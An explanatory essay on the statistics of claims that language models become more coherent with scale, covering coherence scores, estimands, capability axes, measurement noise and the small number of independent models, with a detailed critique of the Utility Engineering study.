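# Statistical design of claims that language models become more or less coherent with scale

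## What a claim of rising coherence across models asserts

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba release models in several sizes and replace them every few months. Researchers have begun to ask whether larger and more capable models are also more coherent, meaning that their answers to separate questions fit together. For instance, a model that picks tea over coffee and coffee over water should also pick tea over water. Researchers usually compute a coherence score for each model, plot the scores against model size or capability, and report whether they rise or fall.

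Interest in the question comes partly from economics and partly from AI safety. People now let models choose purchases and investments for them, and Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a model can reason well and still make choices that reveal no stable preference. Coherence makes a model easier to predict, but as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, a model may satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still pursue a terrible objective.

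*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claims that larger models have more transitive preferences, and much of the later work responds to this claim. Here, a model "prefers" the option it picks when a prompt forces it to choose between two. Transitivity requires that anyone who ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, also ranks L at least as high as N. It is one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out for tests on language models.

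A claim that coherence rises across models has five parts. The first two are a coherence score for each model, here the rate at which its choices are circular, and a capability axis, here accuracy on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. The third is the set of models, which here includes 18 that anyone can download and 5 that are proprietary. The fourth is a line summarising the plotted points, and the fifth is a sentence interpreting the plot as showing what happens as models grow. That interpretation goes well beyond the plot, which shows only that, among these 23 models, those with better exam results had fewer circular choices.

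Another team could make any of these five choices differently and still write the same closing sentence. Published studies disagree on the direction of the trend, perhaps partly because they measured different things under the same name.

### What the scores count

The simplest score is the rate of preference cycles. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a cloud storage account, and the storage account over the kayak. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three prizes can reproduce them. Someone with these preferences who owned the kayak could be led to pay a little to swap it for the storage account, pay again to swap that for the horse, and pay a third time to get the kayak back. Economists call this a money pump. Researchers sample many sets of three options and calculate the share that produce a cycle. Three forced choices have eight possible outcomes, two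 of which are cycles, so a model that answered by coin toss would score 25%.

A second score measures how well a utility function fits the model's choices. Researchers assign each option a number so that the higher number predicts the model's pick as often as possible, then test the predictions on choices they had set aside. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this for seven models in four subject areas and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside, compared with 50% for guessing.

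Agreement with Bayes' theorem concerns beliefs, not preferences. The theorem specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. If the evidence is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, the odds of the first against the second should triple. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which measures how closely the shifts in a model's probabilities follow the shifts that the theorem implies from the model's other probabilities.

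*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests for monotone response, meaning that a model should not choose an option less often when the option is made more attractive. The test compares seven versions of an option, ordered from least to most attractive, with the same alternative. A model that picks the seven versions 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% of the time passes. If the fifth figure drops to 48%, the model fails, because it chose the fifth version less often than the fourth, which is less attractive.

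*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between its repeated answers to the same question rather than from a consistent mistake. The score ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose error comes entirely from variation. Unlike the other scores, it needs a target answer to measure error against. As with the cycle rate, a higher score means less coherence.

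There is no reason to expect all these numbers to move together. A model that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. But it would fail the test with strengthened options as soon as a better version began with a later letter. So "more coherent" has little meaning unless the study identifies which score it used.

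### Four quantities behind one phrase

Even with the score fixed, "coherence rises with scale" can refer to at least four quantities. Statisticians call the quantity that a study aims to estimate its estimand. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) take this idea from clinical trials and ask evaluators to specify the measurement, the population it refers to, how the data are handled and how they are summarised. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction in AI 800-3, between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. In a trend claim, the hardest item to specify is usually the population, meaning which models the study compares and with which others.

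The most ambitious reading is causal, meaning that if a developer trains a larger model in the same way, it will be more coherent than the smaller one would have been. Testing this directly requires training models of different sizes in the same way. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) did so to study how people read Chinese, not to measure coherence. It trained five models on the same Chinese text with the same architecture, ranging from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). Ready-made suites such as Pythia exist for English, but their models are small by commercial standards, and there is no comparable suite for estimating the causal effect in today's largest models.

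A more modest reading is that the claim describes an association within a model family, meaning models from one developer that share a generation, a training recipe and most of their data. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in several languages, chose a grid of model families and sizes to measure this association. The slope within a family, or within-family trend, is closer to the causal effect than a comparison of unrelated models is, but the two can still differ, because a developer may train its small model to imitate its large one or give the sizes different amounts of data. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened since, as *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) notes, publishing a model's weights does not reveal the data and computing power that went into each size.

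The pooled trend is the association across all models on the market, treating each model as a separate point and ignoring families. It may be all a customer needs to choose between products, but it is weak as an explanation because models from different companies differ in much more than size. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which tests forecasting, acknowledges that its main panel mixes models that differ in scale, architecture, data and post-training all at once. To separate these influences, the study also compares the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of a single family, Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, and keeps this estimand separate from the pooled one.

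The last reading is that coherence rises over calendar time, so this year's models are more coherent than last year's. This could be true even if size had no effect. If every developer began to train for consistency in the same year, small and large models would improve together. Coherence would then rise steeply when plotted against release date but stay flat when plotted against size within any one year. Someone forecasting the models of 2028 may care mostly about the trend over time, but they also need a reason to think the practices behind it will continue.

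A pooled claim can be true while the within-family and causal claims are false. In an invented example, company A sells models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each produces a cycle in 8% of triples. Company B sells models with 30, 70 and 200 billion parameters, and each produces a cycle in 2%, because B trains all its models for consistency and A does not. Across the market, larger models are more coherent, and a customer who buys the largest gets a coherent one. Within each family, however, size makes no difference, and if A trained a 200-billion-parameter model in its usual way, it would presumably still produce cycles in 8% of triples. The difference between the companies is a vendor effect, meaning that it comes from data and training practices rather than scale. Conversely, coherence could rise with size in every family while the pooled trend stayed flat, if the company with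 the larger models started from a worse baseline.

### Slope, correlation, confidence interval and p-value

The same six models range from 1 to 200 billion parameters, so an analyst would normally plot their sizes on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor, here ten. The slope reported in trend studies is the change in the score for one such step. The best-fitting line through the six points has a slope of about −3.4, so the cycle rate drops by about 3.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

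The correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line), and here it is −0.89. It does not measure the size of the change. If the two companies' rates had been 8.0% and 7.4%, the correlation would still be −0.89, but the slope would be a tenth as steep, and few people would care about the difference. A reader needs the slope to judge whether scale matters in practice.

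Six models are a small sample, and a different six would give a different line. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The standard 95% interval for the slope runs from about −5.7 to −1.0. The 95% describes the method, not this particular range. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if analysts computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value.

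The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the true slope were zero and every other assumption behind the calculation held. For the six models it is 0.016, or 1.6%, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05 and so counts as "statistically significant". This does not mean that there is a 1.6% probability that the trend is absent. A p-value above 0.05 would not show that there is no trend, either.

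Greenland and colleagues warn that a small p-value signals a poor fit between the data and the whole set of assumptions, without identifying which assumption is at fault. The calculation here assumed that each of the six models departs from the line independently of the rest, but the models fall into two groups of three, one for each company. It therefore produced a small p-value even though size has no effect within either family. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, makes the general point that ignoring such grouping produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

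*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 (p < 0.01) between the rate of cycles and capability across 20 models. For twenty independent points, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.86 to −0.32, which ranges from a very strong relation to a fairly weak one. The study also repeats the calculation without the models that strongly favour whichever option is in a given position. For the remaining fourteen, the correlation is −0.60 and the interval widens to about −0.86 to −0.10. The correlation based only on these models' rank order is −0.43 (p = 0.13). Both estimates are closer to zero than the original, but fourteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, so the last result does not show that the trend has vanished.

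### Why the model is the unit of observation

Answers from language models are easy to collect, so these studies collect many of them. Ajayi and colleagues' main test, for example, requires about 420,000 calls per model. But a claim about what happens as models get larger compares models with one another. Each model supplies one position on the capability axis and one coherence score, so 100,000 answers from eight models provide only eight data points for testing the claim.

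More answers make the estimate of each model's cycle rate more precise. If each of the eight models gives 12,500 answers, each has about 4,000 separate triples, enough to measure a true cycle rate of 5% to within about 0.7 percentage points either way. Ten times as many answers would reduce this margin to 0.2. Neither margin includes the uncertainty about how a ninth model would behave, which depends on how much models of similar capability differ from each other.

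Overcounting independent points greatly lowers the correlation needed for statistical significance. With eight independent points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction for its p-value to fall below 0.05. If an analyst treated the 100,000 answers as independent points, a correlation of about 0.006 would be enough, and almost any accidental difference between the models would appear significant.

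Psychologists have long faced this problem. One participant who reads forty sentences is still one participant, and treating the forty responses as if they came from forty people is called pseudoreplication. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies the same rule to language models in slightly different terms. He calls a single response the "unit of observation" and, when several models are compared, calls the model the "experimental unit". He advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as essentially a description of those models and not to generalise beyond them.

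Questions are the right unit when the claim is that one named model has fewer cycles than another. That claim concerns how the two models would answer further questions of the same kind, so a study needs a large sample of questions. Lin recommends comparing the models question by question in that case, which removes the differences in difficulty between questions. A study with 100,000 answers from eight models can thus rank those eight with some confidence but still provide very little evidence on whether coherence rises with scale.

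## Choosing the measure of capability

A trend study needs a measure of each model's capability as well as its coherence. Five quantities can serve as the capability measure: the number of parameters, the amount of computation used in training, the score on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the release date. All five have risen together over the past decade, and researchers often call any of them "scale". But they can differ a lot for individual models, so the slope of coherence against one does not show how coherence changes with another.

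### Parameters

Parameter count suits the causal and within-family estimands best, because developers deliberately vary size when they release the same generation at 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Across families, it is a poor measure of capability, because developers keep making models of a given size more capable.

Many recent models have two parameter counts because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of the model's many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) has 671 billion parameters in total, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token. These figures are 1.26 tenfold steps apart on a logarithmic axis. With the slope of −3.4 from the invented example of six models, switching from one count to the other would change the model's predicted cycle rate by more than four percentage points. Active parameters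 determine how much calculation goes into each token, and total parameters limit how much the model can store, so there are reasons to use either. A study that includes such models should probably fit the trend with each count and report both results.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so a study that plots results against parameter count must either omit these models or rely on outsiders' estimates. Omitting them excludes many of the leading models on the market. Estimates may be wrong by a large factor, and if they were inferred from how well the models perform, the axis actually measures capability.

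### Training compute

A developer with a bigger budget can train a larger model or use more training text. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, accounts for both. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the standard estimate C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters active for each token.

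Two models can differ greatly in size but little in training compute. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and the later Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion. The formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations for the 70B model and 7.2 × 10²³ for the 8B model. The older model has almost nine times as many parameters but took only 17% more compute, so the two are far apart on a parameter axis and close together on a compute axis.

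Training compute is the natural measure for studying the effect of a larger training budget. However, the figures are missing for closed models without a published size and for open models whose developers don't disclose how much text they used. The formula 6ND, which multiplies the number of parameters (N) by the number of training tokens (D) and by six, is also incomplete. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 to imitate the predictions of a larger model, and 6ND excludes the work that went into that larger model. It also excludes post-training and the compute a model uses to answer. A model therefore has the same training compute whether reasoning is on or off, though its answers may be quite different.

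Even when compute figures are complete, the same amount of compute produces different capability in different model families. Ruan and colleagues write the usual scaling law as log(E) ≈ β log(C) + α, where E is a model's error, C is compute, and α and β differ between families. A single line fitted to models from several families mixes the effect of compute with differences in how efficiently developers use it, which is one reason analysts give each family its own intercept.

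### A single benchmark score

Researchers can run a benchmark on any model that answers questions, even if its developer publishes nothing about it, so using benchmark scores to measure capability lets a study include closed models. Benchmark scores also suit the pooled estimand, because customers can see them but can't see training budgets. *Utility Engineering*, the study behind the claim that larger models have more transitive preferences, uses a benchmark score, and its method shows how much a result can depend on the choice of capability measure.

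Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented the model with two outcomes at a time as options A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which was too many to ask about, so they started with random pairs and added more in rounds, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had so far appeared in few comparisons. The total was 8,965 pairs per model, according to the conference version of the paper. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, to measure how often the model picked each outcome.

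They then fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that a kayak can be worth slightly more in one answer than in the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, the horse has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.32. The denominator is then 0.8, the fraction is 1, and the formula predicts that the model picks the kayak 84% of the time. A computer searches for the 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) that best reproduce the model's choices, and the team checks them against pairs it set aside. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted numbers predict 92.0% of these choices.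 For a program that answers at random, they predict 50.3%.

Besides this fit, the confidence of the choices and the cycle rate, the team computes several more demanding scores. The expected utility property requires that a gamble be worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, so the value of a 50% chance of $100 should be halfway between the values of $100 and nothing. Some gambles state the probabilities. In others, which the team calls implicit lotteries, the model must supply them. For example, the value of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should match the weighted average over the candidates who might win. The team also tests for instrumentality, which means valuing a situation for what it leads to. In one of the 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and 20% if he does not, and the values of working and not working should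 reflect those odds. In the last test, the model answers an open question, such as which painting it would save from a fire, and the team records how often it names the option with the highest fitted utility.

A separate plot shows each score against MMLU accuracy, with the correlation printed as a percentage. The table gives these correlations on the usual scale from −1 to +1, both for the first version Mazeika and colleagues posted (12 February 2025) and for the conference version.

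| Score plotted against MMLU accuracy | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the utility function | −0.767 (loss) | 0.756 (accuracy) |
| Average confidence of choices | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| Logarithm of the cycle rate | −0.787 | −0.787 |
| Departure from expected utility, stated probabilities | −0.909 | −0.874 |
| Departure from expected utility, implicit lotteries | −0.768 | −0.676 |
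| Departure from instrumental values | −0.660 | −0.556 |
| Naming the highest-utility option in open answers | 0.873 | 0.873 |

All seven correlations point towards more coherence at higher MMLU scores. The figure of −0.676 for implicit lotteries already appears in a revision that Mazeika and colleagues posted later in February. If the 23 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation would be about −0.85 to −0.37, so the shifts between versions are small compared with the uncertainty from having so few models. It is also unclear which models each correlation includes, because the text gives 18 open and 5 proprietary models, while the appendix lists 28 open models and the same 5 proprietary ones.

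A plot's title can claim more than its data support, as one plot about power-seeking rather than coherence shows. In the first version of the paper, the plot's title said that power-seeking increases with scale. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and how far a model's utilities favour non-coercive power was 0.327, but with 23 independent models it would have to exceed about 0.41 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the conference version, the correlation was 0.120, and the new title described the alignment with power as "moderate".

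Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle drops below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o is not one of these models, since they give the base-10 logarithm of its probability as −1.61, which corresponds to about 2.5%. The program that answers at random gets −0.484, or 33%, which is higher than the 25% expected from coin tosses. The team evidently counts cycles somewhat differently, so its rates are not directly comparable with those from a simple count.

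The paper mixes three different ideas. The plot titles describe coherence as emerging "with scale", the captions refer to models that "increase in capability", and the text refers to "larger" models. All seven plots have MMLU accuracy on the horizontal axis. They could hardly have used size for the five proprietary models, since the developers have not published it.

How much this matters depends on how closely exam results track size among these models, and readers can check this with the paper's grid of 21 models. Mazeika and colleagues describe the grid as ordered by scale in the text and as sorted by MMLU performance in the caption. In that order, Llama 2 13B comes before Gemma 2 2B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. Eighteen of the 21 are open models with a size in their name, and across these the rank correlation between size and position in the grid is 0.89. Without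 the two models from the older Llama 2 generation, it is 0.98.

Within a single generation, models fall in almost the same order by size as by exam score, so calling the axis "scale" does little harm. For the same reason, comparing those models cannot show whether coherence goes with size or with whatever else raises exam scores. The Llama 2 models could help separate the two, because they are large for their exam scores. Size would be the better explanation if they had far fewer cycles than the small models beside them in the grid, while a similar number would favour capability or newer training methods. But two models from one company are not enough to settle it.

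MMLU has also aged badly as an axis. Leading models have scored around 90% since 2024, and some of the remaining errors are due to ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key. A study of 2026 models would place its best ones at nearly the same point, however much they differ elsewhere. Even before the ceiling, equal distances on the axis are not equal improvements: going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, and going from 90% to 95% removes half. A logistic transformation, which stretches the axis near both ends, helps with this but cannot recover differences that the questions no longer detect. (A ceiling in the coherence score is a separate problem, as it bends the curve vertically.)

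### Composite indices

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of questions, and a capability axis based on it also reflects that benchmark's peculiarities. Ruan and colleagues showed how to combine several benchmarks and relate the combined measure to training compute. They call the method "observational" scaling laws because it uses existing models instead of training new ones.

The analysis began with a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. All 77 are base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. A separate analysis of assistants, including proprietary ones, gave similar results.

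Next they applied principal component analysis, a standard way to compress a table. It finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most between models, then further weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones and capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. The top component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the top three for about 97%. The top component is roughly a weighted average of all the scores, and a study can use it as a measure of capability. The other two mostly separate models that are good at reasoning or programming from models that are not.

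For models whose size and amount of training data were public, the team then plotted the top component against the logarithm of training compute. Within each family, the points lay close to a straight line, S ≈ θ log(C) + ν, where S is capability, C is training compute, and both θ and ν differ between families. The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each family (R² above 0.9). This is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it appears, because a family often comes in only three to five sizes, and a few points that rise steadily will usually lie near some straight line.

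The final step uses one curve for all families to predict another result, such as coherence, from S. Suppose the cycle rate falls by 2 percentage points for each unit of S. If a tenfold increase in compute raises S by one unit in one family and by half a unit in another, it cuts the cycle rate by 2 points in the first family and by 1 point in the second. A slope against a composite index therefore describes how a result changes with capability, and restating it in terms of scale requires the compute figures for each family.

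Using one curve for all families also assumes that equally capable models from different companies will be equally coherent. Ruan and colleagues have evidence that this sort of assumption works for exam-like tasks, but it is much less safe for coherence, because a vendor effect is by definition a difference in coherence between equally capable models from different companies. A study that uses their method should test the assumption first.

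There is also some doubt about what the components measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines construct validity as a psychologist would for an intelligence test. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the abstract quality it is supposed to measure. Benchmarks fall short because models may have seen the questions during training, companies can report results selectively, and human annotators make mistakes.

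Combining many benchmarks should average out some of these faults, but Kearns argues that the usual ways of combining them create new ones. Social scientists use latent factor models, which explain the scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. This works for people, but language models also differ enormously in size, which predicts their scores so strongly that the main "ability" a factor model extracts is largely a stand-in for parameter count. Principal components have the same problem. They also ignore measurement error and account for as much variation as possible, including noise, so they fit the particular benchmarks used too closely.

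Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities influence its benchmark scores, with allowance for error. It fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores for open models, better than a latent factor model did, by measures that penalise complexity. The dominant factor that had seemed to represent size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

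How much this harms a coherence study depends on its estimand. If the study aims to describe the market, it doesn't matter much that a general index partly measures size, since customers get the size along with the capability. But a study that plots coherence against a composite can't conclude that coherence goes with capability rather than size if Kearns is right that the composite strongly reflects size. The structured model might separate the two, but it needs parameter counts, so it cannot include most of the closed models that made a composite attractive.

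Principal components also need a nearly complete table of scores, which is hard to get over several years because developers stop running old benchmarks once they are too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this with a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is a logistic function of a(C − D). Fitting all these numbers together puts an old model tested only on easy benchmarks on the same scale as a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, provided that models in between link the two sets. The scale's units are arbitrary.

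An index of this kind is probably the best available axis for a pooled study that spans several years and includes closed models, but it reduces capability to one number. New results can also shift the scores of old models, because all results enter the same fit, so a study should record the date it took its values. It should also check that the index excludes tests of consistency, since otherwise part of the coherence score would be on both axes.

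### Release date

The release date is public for practically every model and is the right axis for a claim about calendar time, but it is a poor substitute for size. Meta released Llama 3.2 1B in September 2024, two months after Llama 3.1 405B, so the smaller model appears later on a date axis despite having about 400 times fewer parameters.

A slope against date includes the effects of every change that developers made in the meantime. Between Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later, Meta increased the training text more than sevenfold, quadrupled the tokenizer's vocabulary, revised its post-training and added a much larger model. If the newer generation is more coherent, the slope doesn't show which of these changes were responsible. Adding compute as another variable helps only if the sample contains small recent models and large old ones. Otherwise date and compute rise together,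 and the regression can barely separate their effects.

Some models also have more than one release date. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o under the same name during 2024. The list in *Utility Engineering* gives a version date for one Anthropic model, 20 June 2024, but none for GPT-4o. A difference of a few months might matter in a plot that covers eighteen months, though it would hardly matter in one that covers five years.

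### Noise in the axis

A benchmark score or an index is an imperfect measurement of capability, and random errors in it make the trend look flatter than it is. Suppose the coherence score depends on true capability with slope b, but the study sees only true capability plus an error. Fitting a line amounts to dividing the covariance of the two plotted quantities by the variance of the horizontal one. If the error is unrelated to both capability and coherence, it adds nothing to the covariance, which remains b × var(true). It does add to the variance. Therefore

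observed slope = true slope × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

If the standard deviation is 5 points for the models' true scores and 3 points for the error, the variances are 25 and 9. The slope then shrinks to 25/(25 + 9), or 74%, of its true value. A real decline of 1 percentage point in the cycle rate per benchmark point would appear as a decline of 0.74 percentage points. The correlation shrinks by the square root of the same fraction, so −0.80 would become about −0.69.

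On a long benchmark, very little of this error comes from the limited number of questions. MMLU has about 14,000, and a model that answers 70% of them correctly has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Larger errors come from differences in prompts, in the number of worked examples shown and in the software that reads the answers, particularly when a study copies scores from several developers' announcements. Testing every model in the same way removes much of this error. Two sets of scores from different but equally reasonable set-ups also give an estimate of var(error). Dividing the observed slope by the fraction calculated from that estimate corrects the slope but widens its confidence interval.

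The spread of the models' scores matters as much as the quality of the test. MMLU scores in *Utility Engineering* run from about 50% to 90%. If their standard deviation is around 12 points, a measurement error of 3 points shrinks the estimated slope to 94% of its true value. Among a handful of leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same error would shrink it to 31%, in addition to the weakening caused by range restriction itself. A flat trend among leading models may therefore mean only that the capability scores are too noisy to rank them.

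Noise also complicates any comparison between axes. If coherence correlates at −0.8 with a composite index and at −0.6 with one benchmark, the composite may simply contain less error, because averaging has cancelled some of it. The difference would not show that coherence depends on general capability more than on the skill that the single benchmark tests. (Trying several axes and reporting only the strongest is a different problem, which belongs to the planning of a study.)

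The formula holds only when the errors are unrelated to everything else in the plot. Contamination often breaks this condition. If one company's training text contained the exam questions, all of its models score too high and shift to the right, so whatever is distinctive about their coherence appears at a higher capability than it should. The resulting bias can go in either direction.

### Shared format

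An error that affects both axes is worse than random noise because it can create a trend where there is none. MMLU and the forced-choice test of preferences both require the model to answer with a letter, choosing from four options in the first and two in the second. A model that loses track of the options, replies with a sentence instead of a letter, or tends to choose "A" will do badly on both, regardless of its knowledge or preferences.

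A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose three models have the same knowledge and the same transitive preferences, and each would score 80% on a four-option exam if it always followed the format. They follow the format on 100%, 80% and 60% of questions and answer randomly on the rest, so their exam scores are 80%, 69% and 58%. In a preference test that asks about each pair once, a random answer reverses the true preference half the time, so the models reverse 0%, 10% and 20% of their choices. If choices are reversed at rate p, the probability of a cycle among three options is p(1 − p), which gives cycle rates of 0%, 9% and 16%. The cycle rate therefore falls almost linearly as exam score rises, even though the models have the same knowledge and preferences.

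Mazeika and colleagues ask about each pair many times, which averages out failures that vary randomly between replies but doesn't remove a fixed habit, such as always picking "A". They therefore present each pair in both orders, so that a model with this habit counts as choosing each option half the time. They interpret such behaviour as indifference and offer some good evidence from GPT-4o, which answers "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but reliably takes $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. GPT-4o therefore seems to be nearly indifferent between the car and $3,000. The same interpretation less clearly applies to a model with half a billion parameters that picks "A" most of the time. An indifferent model and one that has not understood the question produce the same record after averaging, and the team finds that these order effects become rarer as models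 grow.

Part of that correlation may also arise because both tests measure how much a model knows about the world. To value an implicit lottery consistently, a model has to judge how likely each candidate is to win an election, and MMLU also tests knowledge of politics.

The most extreme correlation in *Utility Engineering*, −0.976, is not comparable with those in the table. It relates MMLU accuracy to how similar the models' utilities are to one another, rather than how coherent they are. For each model, the paper measures the spread of utilities within a group made up of that model and the four others closest to it in that same accuracy. Groups for neighbouring points share most of their models, so the plot is close to a moving average, which smooths away scatter that would otherwise weaken the correlation.

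Some readers of the paper have objected more broadly that small models may have preferences as orderly as those of large ones, but that the method of eliciting them may work better on large models and return mostly noise from small ones. The plot of cycle rates would look the same whether small models' preferences were less orderly or only harder to elicit.

The main reply is that if small models had orderly preferences that the questions failed to bring out, linear probes should have found them. These are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, and Mazeika and colleagues trained them to recover the utility of each outcome. Their main plot of the results, one of the few in the paper to arrange models by size, covers three Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probe was near chance for the smallest model and approached the accuracy of the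 directly fitted utilities for the largest.

This reply is weaker than it appears, because the team trained and tested the probes on the same forced choices whose quality is in dispute. If a small model's answers are mostly noise, a probe has nothing consistent to learn from them and will score near chance even if the model contains a perfectly ordered set of values. Probes on larger models also have more layers to choose from and more dimensions in each. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16, each layer of the larger model is four times as wide, and the plot shows the best layer for each model. If, as defenders of the result argue, larger models generally represent things better and values are no exception, then the probes show a general improvement with size and nothing specific to preferences.

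One further experiment would be to train the same kind of probe on the same models to predict something unrelated to preferences, such as the typical price of an object, and test whether accuracy rises faster with model size for utilities than for this other quantity. Another would be to elicit small models' preferences without asking for a letter, for example by comparing the probabilities they assign to written-out statements of each choice. If their cycle rates then fell to the level of the large models, the original trend would mostly have reflected differences in the ability to follow the format.

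## How many independent models there are

Every confidence interval and p-value in a trend study depends on the number of models. The usual formulas assume that the models are unrelated, but few are. Developers release one model in several sizes, train small models to imitate large ones, and collect much of the same public text as their competitors. A plot can therefore have many more points than independent models.

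### What a handful of points can show

A small number of models provides little evidence, even if the models are unrelated. The table gives the weakest correlation that reaches p < 0.05 in a two-sided test and the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.70.

| Independent models | Weakest significant correlation | 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
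| 8 | 0.71 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.41 | 0.40 to 0.86 |

The threshold also inflates the results that small studies report as significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of five models reaches significance only if it estimates the correlation at 0.88 or more. A rank correlation is even stricter, because the five models must be in perfect order to reach significance (p = 0.017). Swapping two neighbours raises p to 0.083.

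Small samples also make it hard to rule out a trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* repeated its test of circular choices on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Among the 13 models without a strong position bias, the correlation between circular choices and capability was −0.25 (p = 0.42). The 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the result is compatible both with no trend and with the correlation of −0.67 that the study found for all 20 models on its other set of questions.

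A model family usually has only three or four sizes. If size had no effect on coherence, coherence would still rise at every step by chance one time in six with three sizes, and one time in 24 with four. These chances double if the analyst would have been equally interested in a steady fall. With five families of three sizes each, at least one family would show a steady rise by chance about 60% of the time, so the clearest trend among several families is poor evidence that size affects coherence.

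Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, infer a trend from only two model sizes. They gave models 204 logic problems and asked whether the premises imply a conclusion and, separately, whether they imply its negation. Consistent premises cannot imply both, so a model's two probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to no more than 1. The coherence score is the average excess over 1. It fell from 0.166 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to 0.025 for the 3-billion-parameter version. But the larger model scored lower because it gave "yes" a low probability on most questions. Its two probabilities added up to 0.115 on average, compared with 0.674 for the smaller model. Mohammad and Hasan call the pair a controlled natural experiment and suggest that larger models may learn to hedge instead of reasoning better.

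The difference between these two models may well be real, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size. A line always fits two points exactly, so there is no scatter to indicate how far a third model might fall from it. If size had no effect, the larger model would still have the lower score half the time. Mohammad and Hasan report bootstrap intervals, but they come from resampling the 204 problems, so they don't measure variation between models.

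The score also falls with size in the second pair, from 0.284 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.131 for Llama 3.1 8B. But the two models come from different releases, and Meta made the 1B model partly by cutting down the 8B one. With two unrelated pairs, the score would fall in both by chance one time in four. I find the comparison of two models of nearly equal size more informative.

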